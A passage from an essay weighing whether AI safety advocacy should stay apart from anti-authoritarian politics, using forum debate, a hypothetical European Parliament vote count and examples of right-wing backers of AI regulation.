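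If fear was the reason, it had some basis, because in 2025 Trump threatened to take away Harvard's tax-exempt status. But a charity avoiding a lawful subject because it fears the government is also an example of what defenders of democracy warn about. The Toronto landscape builder, who had felt embarrassed to mention his anti-fascist work at the conference, suggests that silence can sustain itself because many people may privately want to discuss the subject but assume that everyone else objects. After he raised it at one table, another participant arranged a meeting to thank him.

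Under his post, a commenter agreed that authoritarianism was a real danger and that people could analyse it without taking sides, but complained that most anti-fascist work looks only at the right. The commenter also claimed that anti-fascist activists are "often just as fascist" as their opponents. The commenter's more careful worry was that a newly elected left-wing government might keep some of the powers its predecessor had seized, and that the next right-wing government would then start with those powers.

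Someone replied that authoritarian communists are a fringe with little chance of gaining power, that anti-fascists hold many different political views, and that no likely left-wing president would do as much damage as the current administration. The first commenter answered that only a narrow group uses the anti-fascist label, and that an action's immediate harm poorly predicts its long-term effects.

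The charge that activists are often just as fascist came with no evidence. The worry about precedents is better founded, since Poland's new government took back the public broadcasters by legally doubtful means and Péter Magyar's party in Hungary can now change the constitution alone. Defenders of democracy who excuse such methods from their own side will find it hard to object when their opponents use them later.

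An organisation can apply a standard neutrally and still criticise one party more often than another, if that party violates the standard more often. It could decide in advance which acts it will oppose, such as ignoring a constitutional court or dismissing judges, and publish every case it finds. It would then have to criticise Greece's conservatives and Slovakia's nominal left as well as the far right.

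European experience also shows that defending democracy need not be a left-wing cause. Magyar is a conservative, and his party sits with the Christian Democrats in the European Parliament. Another participant in the forum discussion expected much useful work against fascism to look like "militarising Europe", which the left has often resisted. The Toronto writer proposed mutual aid, in which neighbours organise help for one another without waiting for the state. Mutual aid avoids party politics more easily, but the critic doubted it would do much against an urgent threat.

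### What AI safety could lose on the right

One reason to fear that AI safety will become a left-wing cause is that it could lose more votes on the right than it gains on the left. In the European Parliament, the Social Democrats, Liberals, Greens and Left have about 312 seats, and the Christian Democrats and the groups to their right have about 380. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 85% of the first bloc and 30% of the second support an AI safety law. It would get about 379 votes and pass, since a majority of all members is 361. If its supporters then became known for campaigning against the right, support might rise to 90% in the first bloc and fall to 20% in the second. The law would then get about 357 votes and could fail.

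No study seems to have measured how large such a loss would be, but AI safety has supporters on the right. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, fought to keep the AI liability law that the Commission withdrew. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a clause that would have stopped American states from regulating AI. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, had campaigned against the clause, and in October he signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, joined a Democrat in proposing a law that would make developers of advanced AI submit their systems to government testing.

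These alliances are uncomfortable for anyone who cares about both dangers. Hawley voted against accepting some of the 2020 presidential election results, and Bannon has spent years helping far-right parties in Europe. An AI safety group can support Hawley's bill without endorsing his view of that election. Praising him as a statesman or helping his campaign would be much harder to justify, because it would also lend him credibility on other subjects.

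Staying silent about democracy may not protect AI safety from attack. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that suited it. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had not joined an anti-fascist campaign, but it had set limits on how a government could use AI, as any serious proposal to prevent AI-enabled coups would have to do.

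Some writers on AI safety think that association with the left has already made "safety" an unwelcome word in Washington, but that officials still listen to arguments about loss of control if someone explains them separately. That supports a division of labour in which organisations that need to talk to every government keep to AI and separate ones take the political risks. The organiser of the democracy side event also recommended this. The event was well attended after only two weeks of preparation, so some people at the conference were willing to work on both threats.

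The division works only if people fund the second kind of organisation. It is also easier in Brussels than in San Francisco, because a European group can criticise an authoritarian party in one country and still find conservatives in other countries who agree with it. An AI policy adviser in Bratislava is less free to criticise, because the government she would criticise is the one whose vote on AI she wants to influence.
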